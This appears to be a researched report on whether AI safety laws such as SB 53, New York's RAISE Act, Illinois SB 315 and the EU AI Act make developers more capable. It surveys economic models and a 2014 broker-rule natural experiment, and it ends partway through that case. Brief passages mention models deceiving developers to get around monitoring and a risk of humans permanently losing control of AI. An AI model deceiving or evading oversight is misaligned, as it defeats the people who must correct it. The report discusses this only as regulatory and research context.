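# Do AI Safety Compliance Requirements Make Developers More Capable?

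## What a capability spillover is and what AI safety rules require

AI safety laws require AI developers to look for dangers in their systems, guard against them and tell a public authority when something goes wrong. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws since 2024. Complying takes engineers, money and computing power that developers could otherwise use to improve their models. But some of what they build to comply, such as records of what their systems did or tools for testing them, may also help them make better models. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger for an AI law.

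A hypothetical company sells software in the EU that ranks job applicants. European law will soon require such software to keep automatic logs, so the company starts recording each application, its score and the version of the model that produced the score. It also builds a search tool so that compliance staff can find the cases that went wrong. Six months later, an engineer on the training team uses the tool to look up a few hundred applicants with strangely low scores. She sees that nearly all had taken parental leave and traces the pattern to a batch of training data that a contractor had labelled badly. The company fixes the labels, and its next model ranks all applicants more accurately.

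The techniques in the story are ordinary. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, lists finding the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour as one use of such a log. It also pairs the log with experiment tracking, which traces a model back to its training data.

A *capability spillover* is a gain in a firm's ability to build or sell more capable AI that comes from an investment it made to meet a safety requirement. A better model that results from such an investment is a spillover, and so is a log that only reassures a nervous customer, since it helps the firm sell. But engineers who build a system to store those logs have less time for other work. The *net effect on capability* is the spillover minus the progress the firm lost by diverting staff, money or computing power to compliance.

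Both sides of that subtraction depend on what the company would have done without the law. If it would have built the log store anyway, the law caused neither the better model nor the lost months. Only *additional investment* counts, meaning what a firm does that it would not have done without the rule. This may shrink the whole effect for the largest developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the first American state law of this kind, includes a legislative finding that the major developers were already voluntarily writing and publishing safety frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same finding. Both legislatures added that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient, so they expected the laws to change something, though perhaps less at the leading developers than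 at those lagging behind.

The law required the log, but it did not require anyone to connect the log to the training data. The company paid for that connection itself. This was a *complementary investment*, which is a further, voluntary investment that pays off only once a firm has made the investment that a rule requires. Without this investment, only the compliance staff might have read the log.

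### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who argue about whether safety rules help developers may be asking whether the firm gains anything, whether it gains more than it spends on compliance, or whether the rules improve safety more than capability. These questions can have different answers.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose the log store takes ten months of an engineer's time, and finding faults with it saves the training team six months. The firm gets a capability spillover but is still four months worse off. If finding the faults saves fifteen months instead, the firm comes out five months ahead, and an official might reasonably worry that a safety law has sped up AI development.

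Whether that worry is justified depends on what happened to safety in the meantime. A more accurate ranking system wrongs fewer applicants, so part of any improvement in safety would have come with the extra capability anyway. *Differential safety progress* is the improvement beyond that. The company that came out five months ahead may have made a lot of it if its compliance staff used the log to catch harms that accuracy alone would not have removed, while the company that lost four months may have made none if its compliance staff never opened the log.

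These distinctions also apply to the evidence. An experiment in which a safety tool improves a model shows that a gain is possible, but not what the engineers could have achieved by working on the model directly. An estimate of compliance costs measures only the loss. Neither reveals much about differential safety progress, because assessing that requires measuring safety separately from capability.

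The answers can also differ between firms. Some costs of meeting a rule, called *fixed compliance costs*, hardly grow with the size of the firm, so they burden small firms more. A rule could therefore slow every developer and still improve the position of the largest ones relative to the rest.

### The laws, their thresholds and their dates

The three state laws, and the strictest European duties on general-purpose models, apply to *frontier developers*, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators identify these firms mainly by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. California's threshold is more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had combined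 revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same two thresholds, as does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and does not depend on revenue. It is also more flexible. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and keeps a comparison of these laws, the EU's AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. People still disagree about where the thresholds should be set.

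The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, which it classifies by their purpose rather than by how much computing power was used to build them. These duties include Article 10, on data, and Article 12, on logs.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months; protect whistleblowers | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
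| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Framework (in more detail), model reports and three-monthly summaries as in California; file a disclosure statement | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in California; file a disclosure statement; hire an independent auditor every year | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
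| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Code of Practice | Developers above 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions both ways | Evaluate models, reduce risks, track incidents, secure the model; under the Code also a framework, model reports and outside evaluators | Under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
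| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Meet quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, and manage that data accordingly | None in this article | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build in automatic logging over the system's lifetime | None in this article | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The state laws leave the most expensive decisions to the developer. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. It doesn't prescribe any tests, but it makes the framework binding. A large developer that breaks its own commitments risks a penalty of up to a million dollars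 per violation, and New York and Illinois raise the ceiling to three million for repeat violations. A firm's obligations therefore depend largely on its own promises, and a firm that promises only what it already does needs to invest very little more. The law may affect it later, if it wants to drop a commitment, because it can do so but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

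Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which dates the governor's signature to 6 July 2026. METR describes it as a procedural audit, in which the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but does not judge whether the models are safe. However, the auditor must also assess in detail the developer's internal controls, which are the arrangements managers use to make sure staff do what the company has undertaken to do, and must recommend improvements where the company has materially departed from the rules. The audit is therefore more than a check on documents, because fixing weak controls can mean changing how the company works.

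In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act briefly sets out four binding duties: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (*Article 55*, reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute). The Code of Practice gives the details, and developers may sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes European guidelines warning that firms that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

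The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and in August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by product-safety law. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, national authorities' slowness in setting up their procedures, and a heavier compliance burden than expected.

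The company that ranks job applicants does not have to keep logs until December 2027, and it is probably not a frontier developer. Article 12 applies to a firm that trains a very large general-purpose model only if the firm itself provides a high-risk system, so the clearest logging duty in any of these laws falls largely on firms that are not at the frontier.

### From duties to tools

A duty is most likely to produce a capability spillover when it leaves the firm with something that the people who train models can use. Laws don't neatly separate the duties that produce tools from those that produce paperwork. appliedAI Institute's *Data Governance* sorts the requirements of Article 10 into engineering work that a firm can automate and process and documentation work, and finds that any one paragraph can contain both. The table below is therefore approximate.

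| Duty | What a firm would build | Use to the training team |
|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs (Article 12); explain what caused an incident (Code of Practice) | Searchable logs | Finding inputs on which a model fails |
| Evaluate models and attack them on purpose (Article 55, Code); assess dangerous capabilities (state frameworks) | Test infrastructure: tasks, and software that runs and scores them | Comparing versions of a model |
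| Manage and document training data (Article 10, Annex XI) | Data records: origin, labelling, cleaning, versions | Tracing and repairing bad data |
| Give evaluators deep access to a model (Code) | A way into the model's internal workings; perhaps interpretability tools | Depends on whether the firm also studies what it finds there |
| Keep model weights secure (all except Articles 10 and 12) | Access controls and monitoring against theft | Little, though it keeps rivals from copying the model |
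| Publish frameworks and model reports, file statements, notify staff of their rights | Documents | None |

Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires logs that make it possible to recognise when a system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and to monitor it after sale and in operation. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, calls to other software, model versions and errors, which is roughly what an engineer would want when looking for faults in training. The paper argues that such logs are not enough to comply where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confused delegation or poor oversight. If regulators agreed, firms would have to record much more about how people use their systems, though it's less obvious that those extra records would improve a model.

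SB 53 does not require logging, but some of its provisions are hard to meet without logs. For example, developers must report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A firm that keeps no record of what its models do is unlikely to notice such deception. The reporting deadline alone gives it no reason to look, because the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident, and in Illinois the 72 hours start only when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The reason has to come from the framework, which must cover the risk of models circumventing oversight inside the company. The Code of Practice has stricter requirements. In METR's summary, an incident report under the Code must analyze the root cause and describe the chain of events, which would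 be hard without logs, and the firm must keep its documentation for at least five years.

**Test infrastructure.** Article 55 requires evaluation with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. *Recital 114*, in the Act's preamble, emphasises testing before a model first reaches the market. Under the Code, evaluators should also have adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, and METR reports a recommended minimum of twenty working days with the model before release. Independent evaluators should test each new frontier model, unless it counts as similarly safe to or safer than an earlier one, and should test the most capable models again at least every six months.

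Safety testing rules could produce a spillover because the software that gives a model thousands of tasks and scores the answers works much the same way whether the tasks concern pathogens or spreadsheets. But a frontier developer needs such software to build a model anyway, so the law may mostly add the dangerous tasks, which are the part of the testing with the least commercial use.

**Data records.** The European legislators expected good data practice to improve products. The preamble passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* ties high-quality data to the performance of AI systems as well as to safety and non-discrimination. European Commission's *Article 10* requires that data sets meet quality criteria and that firms manage them in a way that suits the system's purpose. The original 2024 wording, which Better Regulation reproduces, lists design choices, the origin of the data, and preparation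 such as labelling, cleaning and enrichment. A firm that took these requirements seriously would have the records that the engineer in the invented case needed.

Developers of general-purpose models have a lighter duty. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that they must draw up technical documentation, keep it current and give it to the authorities on request, with some exceptions for open-source models. Prighter's *Annex XI* lists the required contents, which include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the type, provenance and curation of the data. The developer has to describe its data but doesn't have to improve it. A developer with poor records would have to create better ones, while one with good records would mostly reformat them.

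**Paperwork.** Several duties only produce a document. The basic model report in SB 53 lists a web address, a contact method, a release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and a developer may include all of it in the model card it already publishes. New York's disclosure statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. Developers post whistleblower notices on a wall or send them by letter. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) reports that the AI Office issued a template for the public summary of training content in July 2025. That summary is also paperwork, unless a firm has to reconstruct where its data came from to complete it.

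The quarterly summaries are a borderline case because writing one is paperwork, but the assessment behind it may involve real testing. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, and the framework must explain how the developer assesses those risks, so the amount of testing again depends on the developer's own plan.

### Whether any of these laws requires interpretability work

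Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. It is especially relevant to the argument about spillovers because a firm that understood its models' inner workings could presumably use that knowledge to improve them as well as to check them. A law requiring interpretability research would be an unusually direct test of whether safety requirements make developers more capable.

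None of the three state acts requires interpretability work or even mentions it. A developer could choose to include such work in its framework, and would then have to keep that promise. Article 55 doesn't mention interpretability either, but it refers to tools that reflect the state of the art, which could come to include interpretability methods if these became a standard part of evaluation.

The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring interpretability research. According to METR's summary, adequate access for evaluators "may include" a model's activations, as far as the model's security allows. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and most interpretability research starts from them. The summary lists no duty to analyse them, so a developer could meet this part of the Code by building a secure way for outsiders to read them, without employing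 any interpretability researchers. Any spillover from interpretability would thus come from work that firms chose to do, at most with some encouragement from the rules, and would be hard to count as additional investment.

### Why the evidence has to come from elsewhere

In a natural experiment, researchers find a rule that applies to some firms but not to similar ones, and compare how the two groups change after it takes effect. If the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the difference in how they changed is the effect of the rule.

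AI laws don't yet offer a good natural experiment. Few firms are above the thresholds, and they differ from those below in almost every way that matters, including how much computing power they can afford. The state laws also arrive within two years of each other and mostly bind the same companies, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The postponed European duties may offer a better test, because between December 2027 and August 2028, Articles 10 and 12 will bind the makers of stand-alone high-risk systems but not those whose AI sits inside regulated products. That would allow a comparison, though only over eight months and between quite different companies, such as sellers of recruitment software and makers of lifts. Until then, the natural experiments that bear on capability spillovers come from finance and data protection, where comparable duties have applied to some firms and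 not others for long enough to produce results.

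## What economic models predict

*RegTech*, a paper on American brokers by Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues, includes the simplest economic model of a capability spillover in a footnote. The model is meant to explain why brokers that had to tighten their internal controls in 2014 later bought other software that no rule required. The paper's explanation is that the rule had already made the brokers pay for the expensive part.

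Suppose a rule requires a firm to install a record-keeping system that costs 10. A further tool, which works only with that system, costs 4 and brings the firm a benefit of 9. Without the rule, the firm would have to spend 14 to get 9, so it buys neither. Under the rule, it has to spend the 10 anyway. Economists call this a *sunk cost*, meaning money that is gone whatever the firm does next. The firm then only has to decide whether to pay 4 for a tool worth 9. It buys the tool, which reduces its net loss from 10 to 5.

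These numbers don't meet the condition printed in the footnote, F1 < B < F1 + F2, because 9 is less than 10. But the argument works even if the benefit doesn't exceed F1, as long as the tool is worth its price once the system is in place (B > F2) and not worth the price of the tool and system together (B < F1 + F2). The table keeps the same costs and varies the benefit.

| Benefit of the tool | Without the rule | Under the rule | Change in profit |
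|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Buys nothing (0) | Buys the system only (−10) | −10 |
| 9 | Buys nothing (0) | Buys both (−5) | −5 |
| 13 | Buys nothing (0) | Buys both (−1) | −1 |
| 20 | Buys both (+6) | Buys both (+6) | 0 |

The rule leads the firm to invest in a new tool only when the benefit is 9 or 13. At a benefit of 3 the tool isn't worth having, and at 20 the firm already has it.

The mandate never raises the firm's profit, even if the system supports many tools. It may well support many, since several departments can use the same data without interfering with each other, as Charoenwong and colleagues point out. Two tools like the one worth 9 would reduce the firm's loss to zero. Three would give it a profit of 5, but then the firm would have installed the system without a mandate. So a firm that knows its own interests can recover some, or at best all, of what a mandate costs it.

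Compliance can improve a developer's model while reducing its profit. In the case of the company that ranks job applicants, F1 is the cost of the log store, F2 is the cost of connecting the logs to the training data, and B is the value of a more accurate model. The company spends 14 and gets back 9, so it ends up with a better model and less money. The net effect on its capability depends on where the 14 came from. If it came from shareholders, the company has gained capability at their expense. If it came from the training team's budget, the team gave up 14 worth of other projects for one that returned 9. Assuming those projects would at least have covered their costs, the model is worse than it would have been without the law.

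People who expect safety rules to speed developers up and people who expect the rules to slow them down can both accept the sunk-cost model. They probably disagree mainly about whether compliance displaces work on models, and how much the displaced work would have achieved.

The model also suggests that a mandate is more likely to change what mid-sized firms buy, and so produce spillovers, than to change what the largest developers buy. The benefit of a tool usually grows with the firm's size, since a slightly more accurate AI model is worth more to a company with a hundred million users than to one with a thousand, while the tool's cost may grow much less. The largest developers are therefore likely to resemble the firm with a benefit of 20, which already owns both.

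### Can a rule pay for itself?

Some economists think a rule can leave a firm better off. The best-known form of this idea is the *Porter hypothesis*, which Michael Porter of Harvard Business School proposed in 1991 and developed with Claas van der Linde in 1995. They were writing about pollution, which they saw as a sign of waste because a factory that pours a chemical into a river has usually paid for that chemical. They argued that a strict but well-designed rule makes managers look for the waste, and that the savings may exceed the cost of complying.

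Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer later distinguished three versions of the claim. In the *weak* version, rules lead firms to innovate in ways they otherwise wouldn't have. In the *strong* version, the innovation repays the whole cost of compliance and leaves the firm more profitable. The sunk-cost model is consistent with the weak version, since the firm buys a tool it would have passed over, but it contradicts the strong one. In the *narrow* version, rules that set a goal and leave the method open produce more innovation than rules that prescribe a technique. California's SB 53 is quite close to a rule that leaves the method open, because it lets developers choose their own tests.

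The weak version of the Porter hypothesis is easy to accept, because almost any firm that faces a new constraint will invent something to cope with it, though the invention may be useless for other purposes. The strong version assumes that firms overlook profitable investments until a regulator pushes them. Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected in 1995 that managers are unlikely to miss profitable opportunities that regulators can see. Porter's defenders reply that managers have limited attention, that a manager whose bonus depends on this year's results will put off a project that pays off in three years, and that a firm may hold back because rivals would copy whatever it found. Only the last reason is compatible with a firm that makes no mistakes.

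Reviews of the evidence mostly support the weak version. In 1997, Jaffe and Palmer found that American manufacturing industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose, but found little sign that they patented more. Stefan Ambec and colleagues reviewed two decades of research in 2013 and judged the weak version fairly well supported and the evidence on the strong version mixed. In 2018, Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb pooled results from 103 publications on regulation and competitiveness. The most common result was no statistically significant effect, and positive effects were more likely in studies of whole regions or countries than in studies of firms or industries.

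That last pattern is a reason for caution in using the hypothesis to predict how a rule will affect a particular AI developer. A country can gain from a rule because better firms take business from worse ones, even if compliance costs each firm money. An AI company may also be overlooking less than a paper mill, which might go for years without measuring what leaves through its drains. A frontier developer spends billions on computing power and competes on small differences between models, so it would probably soon notice an easy way to improve its training, though it might miss one that takes months of tedious work on old data.

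### Safety research that also speeds up capability

Unlike these two theories, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a frontier developer divides its computing power. It also includes an explicit number for the capability spillover. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers one lab during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts. The lab splits its computing power among capability research, safety research, and serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the risk of every later AI model causing humans to permanently lose control of AI.

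The pace at which capability advances is

pace = φ × (xK)^ε

where K is the lab's total computing power, x is the share it gives to capability research, and φ measures how productive that research is with the models the lab already has. The exponent ε sets how strongly the pace responds to computing power. Gan uses ½, so a lab that halves its research share still moves at about 71% of its former pace. It loses surprisingly little time, finishing in 22.1 months instead of 18, because its computing power doubles every six months and the slower lab reaches the later stages with more of it.

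At the starting point, 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Without a spillover, changing the research share to x multiplies the pace by (x/50)^½. With one, the multiplier becomes

((x + 0.2s) / (50 + 0.2 × 5))^½

where s is the safety share in percent. The spillover parameter of 0.2 means that five units of computing power spent on safety research advance capability as much as one unit spent on capability research. The next table works out what happens when the lab triples its safety share from 5% to 15%, taking the extra ten points either from capability research or from customers.

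| Capability research / safety / customers (%) | Pace without spillover | Pace with spillover | Months to finish without spillover | Months to finish with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 5 / 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 40 / 15 / 45 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 19.3 | 19.0 |
| 50 / 15 / 35 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 18.0 | 17.8 |

When the ten points come out of capability research, the lab slows down, because the spillover from safety work makes up for less than a quarter of the lost pace. When they come out of the computing power that serves customers, the same safety work makes the lab slightly faster than it was before. Each extra unit of safety work adds 0.2 to the formula's numerator, and each unit taken from capability research subtracts 1, so the net effect on capability is positive only if less than a fifth of the extra safety compute comes out of capability research.

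Gan then considers a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing which of 13 possible technologies describes how safety research works. Three of them include the spillover. In some of the others, safety research is less productive than expected, or its results protect less against stronger models. In every case, the rule must keep customers' losses and delay within set limits. Gan scores the rule by *regret*, which is the probability of catastrophe under it minus the probability under the best rule of the same kind that a fully informed regulator could have picked.

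Without a spillover, the regulator loses little from ignorance. Regret is at most 0.28 percentage points in the main cases and at most 1.13 when Gan varies the model's other parameters. With a spillover, the worst regret ranges from 4.8 to 8.4 points in the main cases and from 7.2 to 10.7 in the variants.

Nearly all of the regret in those numbers is a missed opportunity rather than danger that the spillover adds. In one main case, the rule keeps capability research at 50% and raises safety research to 14.5%, at customers' expense. The probability of catastrophe is 58.05% without a spillover and 58.68% with one. The spillover adds about 0.6 points because capability arrives a little sooner and safety knowledge has less time to build up, while the regret is 5.44 points. With a spillover, safety research brings customers better models earlier, so they lose less than the regulator feared, and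 the same limit on their losses would have allowed much more safety work.

In this model, a regulator who doesn't notice the spillover requires too little safety. That is quite different from the worry that a safety law will accidentally speed up AI. In the same setting, knowing in advance whether the spillover existed would cut the worst-case regret from 5.90 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research was unusually unproductive would not reduce it. Gan assumes that this knowledge is free and perfect, which it wouldn't be.

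All these figures follow from assumed inputs. Gan chose the parameter of 0.2 rather than measuring it, and compares it only with zero. The 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents the results as a scenario, not as estimates. The model counts only the computing power that a lab spends on safety research, so the parameter does not capture any spillover from a log store, however large.

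### When safer labs race faster

A lab with competitors may respond to safety work by changing its speed. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three labs in the same kind of takeoff period. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to give to capability research. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have.

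Each of the three labs weighs how much another month of delay would reduce the danger against what the lab would lose by waiting. In the main scenario, a lab accepts the delay only if it cuts the accumulated hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this threshold, another 0.5 comes from each lab counting only its own third of the danger its speed creates, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the prize. If the labs agreed on a common speed, none could gain on another and each would bear the full consequences, so a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough to justify waiting. The labs finish in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under the common speed.

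If every lab has to do more safety research, less danger remains, so a month of delay averts less of it and the labs speed up. When Gan raises the safety share from 5% to 10% of computing power, the labs increase capability research from 50% to 58.9%. At a safety share of 25%, they devote the remaining 75% to capability research, which by the model's formula moves the end of the takeoff period from 18 months to just under 16. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 53.6%, but under the common rule the same safety share would reduce it to 4.1%.

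The same thing happens if safety research becomes more productive while its share stays at 5%. If each month of safety research yielded a quarter more knowledge and the labs kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would drop from 75% to 63%. But the labs speed up, so the probability drops only to about 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain in safety.

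The labs push harder because doing so has become less dangerous, not because of any capability spillover. An outside observer would still see faster progress follow safety requirements, and might well conclude that the safety work had made the labs better at building AI.

Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. In the model, such audits can reduce risk by improving safety work, but they don't slow the race, even if the law requires them. The same reasoning would apply to the laws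 in California, New York and Illinois, except where a developer's own framework commits it to stop or slow down at some level of danger.

The prediction rests on strong assumptions. In the model, only fear of catastrophe slows capability research, and customers bring in no money until the takeoff period ends, so a lab loses no revenue by moving computing power away from them. Real labs need that revenue, and they run short of chips, staff and good ideas. A lab that is already going as fast as its money allows can't respond to better safety by going faster. A lab that thinks catastrophe very unlikely would have little reason to speed up, since a further reduction in risk would hardly change its calculations. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race at all. The 26% to 34% is therefore best taken as an illustration of how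 labs could offset part of a safety gain by speeding up, not as an estimate of how much of a real law's benefit would be lost.

### Standards for model makers and for the firms that use their models

Often one company builds a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular job. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that the effect of a safety standard depends heavily on which company it binds. A weak standard that binds only the adapting company can make the final product less safe than having no standard.

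An example with invented numbers illustrates the simplest version of the economic model. A developer adds some safety to an AI model, and then a second firm adapts the model and adds more. The final product earns 2 for each unit of total safety, and the two firms split this revenue equally. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit costs more than the last.

| Minimum standard | Safety the model maker adds | Safety of the final product | Model maker's profit | Adapting firm's profit |
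|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the adapting firm only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 for the model maker, 1.2 for the adapting firm | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With no standard, the model maker and the adapting firm each add 0.5 to the product's safety score, for a total of 1.0. A standard of 0.8 changes the model maker's incentives even though the product already exceeds it, because the adapting firm must now reach 0.8 whatever the model maker does. The model maker can then stop spending on safety and still collect its half of the revenue, which leaves it slightly richer, while the adapting firm pays for all the safety work.

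When standards apply to both firms, the product is safer and both make more money. Without standards, they invest too little because each pays the whole cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the resulting revenue. The standards commit each firm to investing more. Profits rise even though neither firm had overlooked anything, so this result comes closer to the strong Porter hypothesis than the sunk-cost model allows. In the fuller version of the model, where firms also choose how well the product performs, Laufer and colleagues find that well-placed standards can raise both performance and safety.

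*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar chain, in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms and all of them can invest in safety by collecting more training data. In this model, a minimum standard for either the supplier or the firms never reduces total safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified cost function and their omission of competition and the details of bargaining.

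It probably also matters whether firms negotiate revenue before or after they invest. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the firms agree on how to split the revenue before the model maker decides how much to invest, so it gets the same share whether it does the safety work or leaves it to someone else. In Tsoy's model, the supplier invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards. A supplier that neglects safety then can't charge as much, because its customers will have to spend more of their own money to reach the standard. Tsoy's model may better fit developers that sell access at prices they can revise, while the model by Laufer and colleagues may better fit those tied into long revenue-sharing agreements.

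In Tsoy's model, a strict standard reduces profits, so the firms may stop using AI, or the supplier may leave the market. Either outcome would reduce capability without any spillover to offset the loss. However, the model has only one main supplier, leaves out catastrophic risks, and assumes that extra safety data never makes a model less useful. Its conclusions therefore apply more to ordinary errors, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, than to the dangers that the frontier laws address. A frontier developer facing a strict state law could also withdraw from that state and keep training.

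Once its high-risk duties start, European law will bind both the makers of general-purpose models and the firms that build high-risk products on them. This resembles the arrangement that does best in the economic model by Laufer and colleagues. The rules are more likely to backfire for smaller general-purpose models, whose makers have to write documentation but don't have to meet a safety standard, even when another firm builds a high-risk product on them.

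### When rivals share the benefits

Tsoy's supplier tends to invest too little in safety because other firms receive part of the value. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a related argument about safety research. The firm that develops an idea pays for it up front, but competitors can copy ideas more easily than machines. If a developer spends heavily on a new way to control AI systems, its rivals may use the method a year later at almost no cost. Each developer would therefore rather wait for another to go first, and the industry does too little of this research.

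Trout doesn't apply this to all safety work. Developers have invested heavily in training models on human ratings of their answers, because that makes a product better as well as safer. They also have a reason to reduce the false statements that models present as fact, since the company that solved this problem would have a large advantage over its competitors. Trout thinks there is too little exploratory research and too little work on rare catastrophes, which few customers will pay extra to avoid.

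This suggests that safety mandates are unlikely to produce large capability spillovers. Developers already have the strongest reason to do the safety work that most improves their products, so requiring it adds little. A mandate would mainly add work that developers neglect because it benefits them so little. In the sunk-cost model, the first kind of work corresponds to the tool worth 20, and the second may correspond to the tool worth 3.

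The argument is plausible, but Trout doesn't measure how much research leaks or how much more developers would fund if it didn't. The supporting evidence includes a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. They may be right, but their answers can't show whether safety research gets too little priority because of leakage, haste or lack of interest. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance business, and recommends compulsory insurance for frontier developers. The company did not fund the research.

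A rule can help with leakage if it makes every developer contribute. Suppose four developers can each carry out a research project that costs 10 and produces a finding worth 6 to every one of them. Each project would be worth 24 to the industry but only 6 to the developer paying for it, so nobody starts one. If a law makes them carry out four different projects, each developer spends 10 and gets 24, but if they all do the same project, each spends 10 and gets only 6. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer covering all the major developers, partly because it could concentrate the research in one place and avoid this duplication.

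Leakage has a different effect on a race for capability, where it can remove the reward for speed. Gan considers an extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead of the others, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, labs publish late and only in part, and publication also helps foreign competitors, which Gan leaves out. But the case suggests that if safety work does produce capability gains, they give a firm an extra reason to race when it can keep them to itself. Gains that spread quickly raise the level of the whole industry without giving anyone much of a lead.

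Leakage also makes spillovers hard to detect by comparing firms. Suppose the law binds only two of the four developers, their projects differ, and the findings improve everyone's models. Each of the four gains 12. The two bound by the law net 2 after paying for their projects, while the other two keep the full 12. A researcher comparing the two groups' models would find no difference and report a spillover of zero.

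## The 2014 controls rule for US brokers, a natural experiment

The sunk-cost model comes from a study of American brokers that is also the closest anyone has come to measuring a compliance spillover. Charoenwong and colleagues (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 2024) followed several thousand brokers through a legal change that required a small group of them to prove that their internal controls worked. Those brokers invested in new technology and then received fewer customer complaints. They also made less money, and smaller firms bore most of the loss.

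### What the rule required, and of whom

Some brokers, called *carrying* brokers, hold their customers' money and securities. The others promptly pass on any assets they receive, usually to a carrying broker. Customers seldom know which kind they are dealing with, because the fees and advice are much the same, but a carrying broker has far more opportunity to lose or steal their assets. Bernard Madoff's fraud and the failure of MF Global, a carrying broker, made regulators worry about this risk.

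Carrying brokers already had to keep enough liquid assets to cover their obligations, separate customers' assets from their own, and count the securities they held every quarter. In July 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) amended Rule 17a-5, the rule on brokers' annual reports. For financial years ending on or after 1 June 2014, a carrying broker must file a compliance report stating whether its controls over these duties worked throughout the year. An independent auditor must examine the report's main statements. The SEC's *Broker-Dealer Reports* (2017), a guide for small firms, says a broker must tell its customers if the auditor's report identifies a material weakness in those controls.

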